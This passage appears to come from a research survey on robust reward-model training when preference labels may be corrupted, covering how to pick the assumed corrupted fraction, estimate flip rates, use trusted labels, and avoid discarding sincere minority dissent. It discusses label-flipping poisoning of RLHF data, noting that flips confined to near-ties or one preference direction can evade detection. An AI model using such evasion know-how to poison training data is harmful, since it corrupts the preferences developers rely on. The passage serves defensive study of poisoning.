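For each method, dataset and random seed, they then picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean policy on held-out comparisons. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least 20%, and the guarantee didn't cover the other 21. The K that works best is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels an attacker flipped. A developer couldn't choose K this way, because it requires a policy trained on clean labels.

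### Choosing the corrupted fraction

Most guarantees for trimming and filtering limit the error to an amount that grows with the assumed corrupted fraction, and they apply only if the true fraction is no larger than the assumed one. Assuming too large a fraction weakens the guarantee and often makes the estimate worse.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a way to use a robust method without knowing what fraction of the data is corrupted. The learner runs the method at several assumed fractions and picks the smallest fraction whose estimate is consistent with the estimates at all the larger ones.

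For example, suppose the guaranteed error is four times the assumed fraction. At assumed fractions of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the method estimates a reward gap of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.6. The first three estimates agree within their guaranteed errors of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The last differs from the third by 0.5, more than the 0.3 possible if both guarantees held, so the learner chooses 1.1. Jain and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding between the fractions tried, the chosen estimate's error is at most three times what the learner could have guaranteed by knowing the true fraction. No such rule can guarantee a factor below two.

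The procedure requires a number for the guaranteed error, but the published bounds for reward models leave constants unspecified, so a developer can't easily run this check. Jain and colleagues leave regression as an open problem.

Some filters hardly need to know what fraction of the data is corrupted. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most estimators gave nearly identical results; the exception was a gradient-descent method, which got worse when the assumed level was too low. A filter can keep removing points until no direction has excess variance, whatever the assumed level. Vote counts offer no similar stopping rule, because honest annotators could as plausibly split 65–35 as 75–25.

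A learner can estimate the fraction of flipped labels from the labels themselves if the flips are random and some comparisons are easy enough. Random flips at rate q keep the share of dissenting labels at q or above, however large the reward gap. If annotators appear to reject an obviously better response 5% of the time, the flip rate is probably about 5%. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits the reward on four fifths of the comparisons and estimates this kind of flip rate on the rest, because an estimate from the training comparisons would be too low. But an attacker who flips only near-ties leaves the easy comparisons clean, so an estimate that assumes random flips could be close to zero.

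Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the fraction of false labels from the fitted Hölder-DPO model, assuming that such labels have almost no probability under the true preferences. On film reviews, their estimate tracked the share of randomly flipped labels up to 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of the labels flipped, it ranged from 24% to 44%, depending on the loss parameter κ. The original labels in that test always favoured the review that a sentiment model scored higher, so the data contained no honest disagreement that could be mistaken for flips.

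Real annotators disagree. When the model is very confident, Fujisawa and colleagues' formula reduces to the share of labels that contradict the model, so an honest 750–250 split would give an estimate of 25% contamination. Their estimate for HH-RLHF, with no flips added, was also about 25%. Some of those labels may well be wrong, but we can't tell how many from the estimate.

### What a few trusted labels add

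Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the flip rate by cross-validation. If the held-out labels contain the same flips and the learner scores predictions by the ordinary loss, cross-validation favours making no correction. Tuning on trusted labels avoids this problem. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes each method it compares on clean validation data. In one version, it chooses the cutoff for its own method from three candidates by how well the resulting fits predict the clean labels.

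Trusted labels can also be used to estimate error rates that vary between comparisons. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that its estimates of these rates converge to the true ones, separately for each direction of error. The proof assumes that every comparison has trusted comparisons with very similar features, and that both outcomes occur among them. A handful of trusted labels is unlikely to satisfy both assumptions when comparisons have thousands of features.

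By a rough calculation, 75 trusted labels on one preference are enough to distinguish an honest 75–25 split from a corrupted 65–35 one at two standard errors. But if a developer draws 1,000 trusted comparisons at random from the dataset with 100 directions, each direction gets only about ten. A targeted attack on one direction could then easily go unnoticed. It makes more sense to collect trusted labels for the preferences whose reversal would do the most harm.

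### Dissenters and attackers

Suppose 750 labels favor A and 250 favor B. Trimming 10% of the labels, all from the B side, reduces B's share from a quarter to a sixth. This repairs the data if an attacker supplied the trimmed labels, but if they came from people who sincerely prefer B, the reward model now understates how many of them there are.

Jain and colleagues show with an example why no algorithm can tell from the data alone whether unusual values are false or come from a real minority. Suppose nine tenths of the observations are 0 and one tenth are 21. The true mean is 0 if the 21s are false and 2.1 if they are real. The observations are the same in both cases, so a learner that knows neither the corrupted fraction nor the spread of honest data can't give an estimate that is close to the true mean in both.

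*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two sources of disagreement. Inattention and unclear instructions produce noise, which developers can reduce by fixing the mistakes or the task. Disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences is information that developers should record. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a similar case, citing earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A robust loss that discounts labels most annotators disagree with could have the same effect, and developers may not notice because nobody explicitly takes a vote.

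*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position for image generators. It counts noisy labels among minority preferences and aims to correct the minority's "negative influence" by favouring labels that better match the general public's preferences. This may suit a product with one setting for everyone, but it treats disagreement with the majority as evidence that a label is wrong.

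Keeping every vote also means keeping the malicious ones. If an attacker flips 100 of A's wins, the ordinary fit counts those labels as though a tenth of the annotators had sincerely changed their minds. Cleaning can also help when nobody is malicious. After Fujisawa and colleagues removed the labels their method flagged in HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the trained models' responses more often for every training method they tried. Many of the removed examples involved harmful requests where both responses complied, so annotators had no good option. But GPT-4 was the only judge, so the test couldn't show whether the models had become worse at matching any group's preferences.

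Some defences, such as caps on labels per annotator or on the size of feature differences, avoid the conflict because they ignore how people vote and so apply equally to the majority and to dissenters. Neither cap can catch an annotator who lies about one topic while staying within it. Trusted labels can help there, provided that the trusted annotators include people from the groups whose votes look suspicious, since a trusted set drawn only from the majority would make sincere dissent look like corruption.
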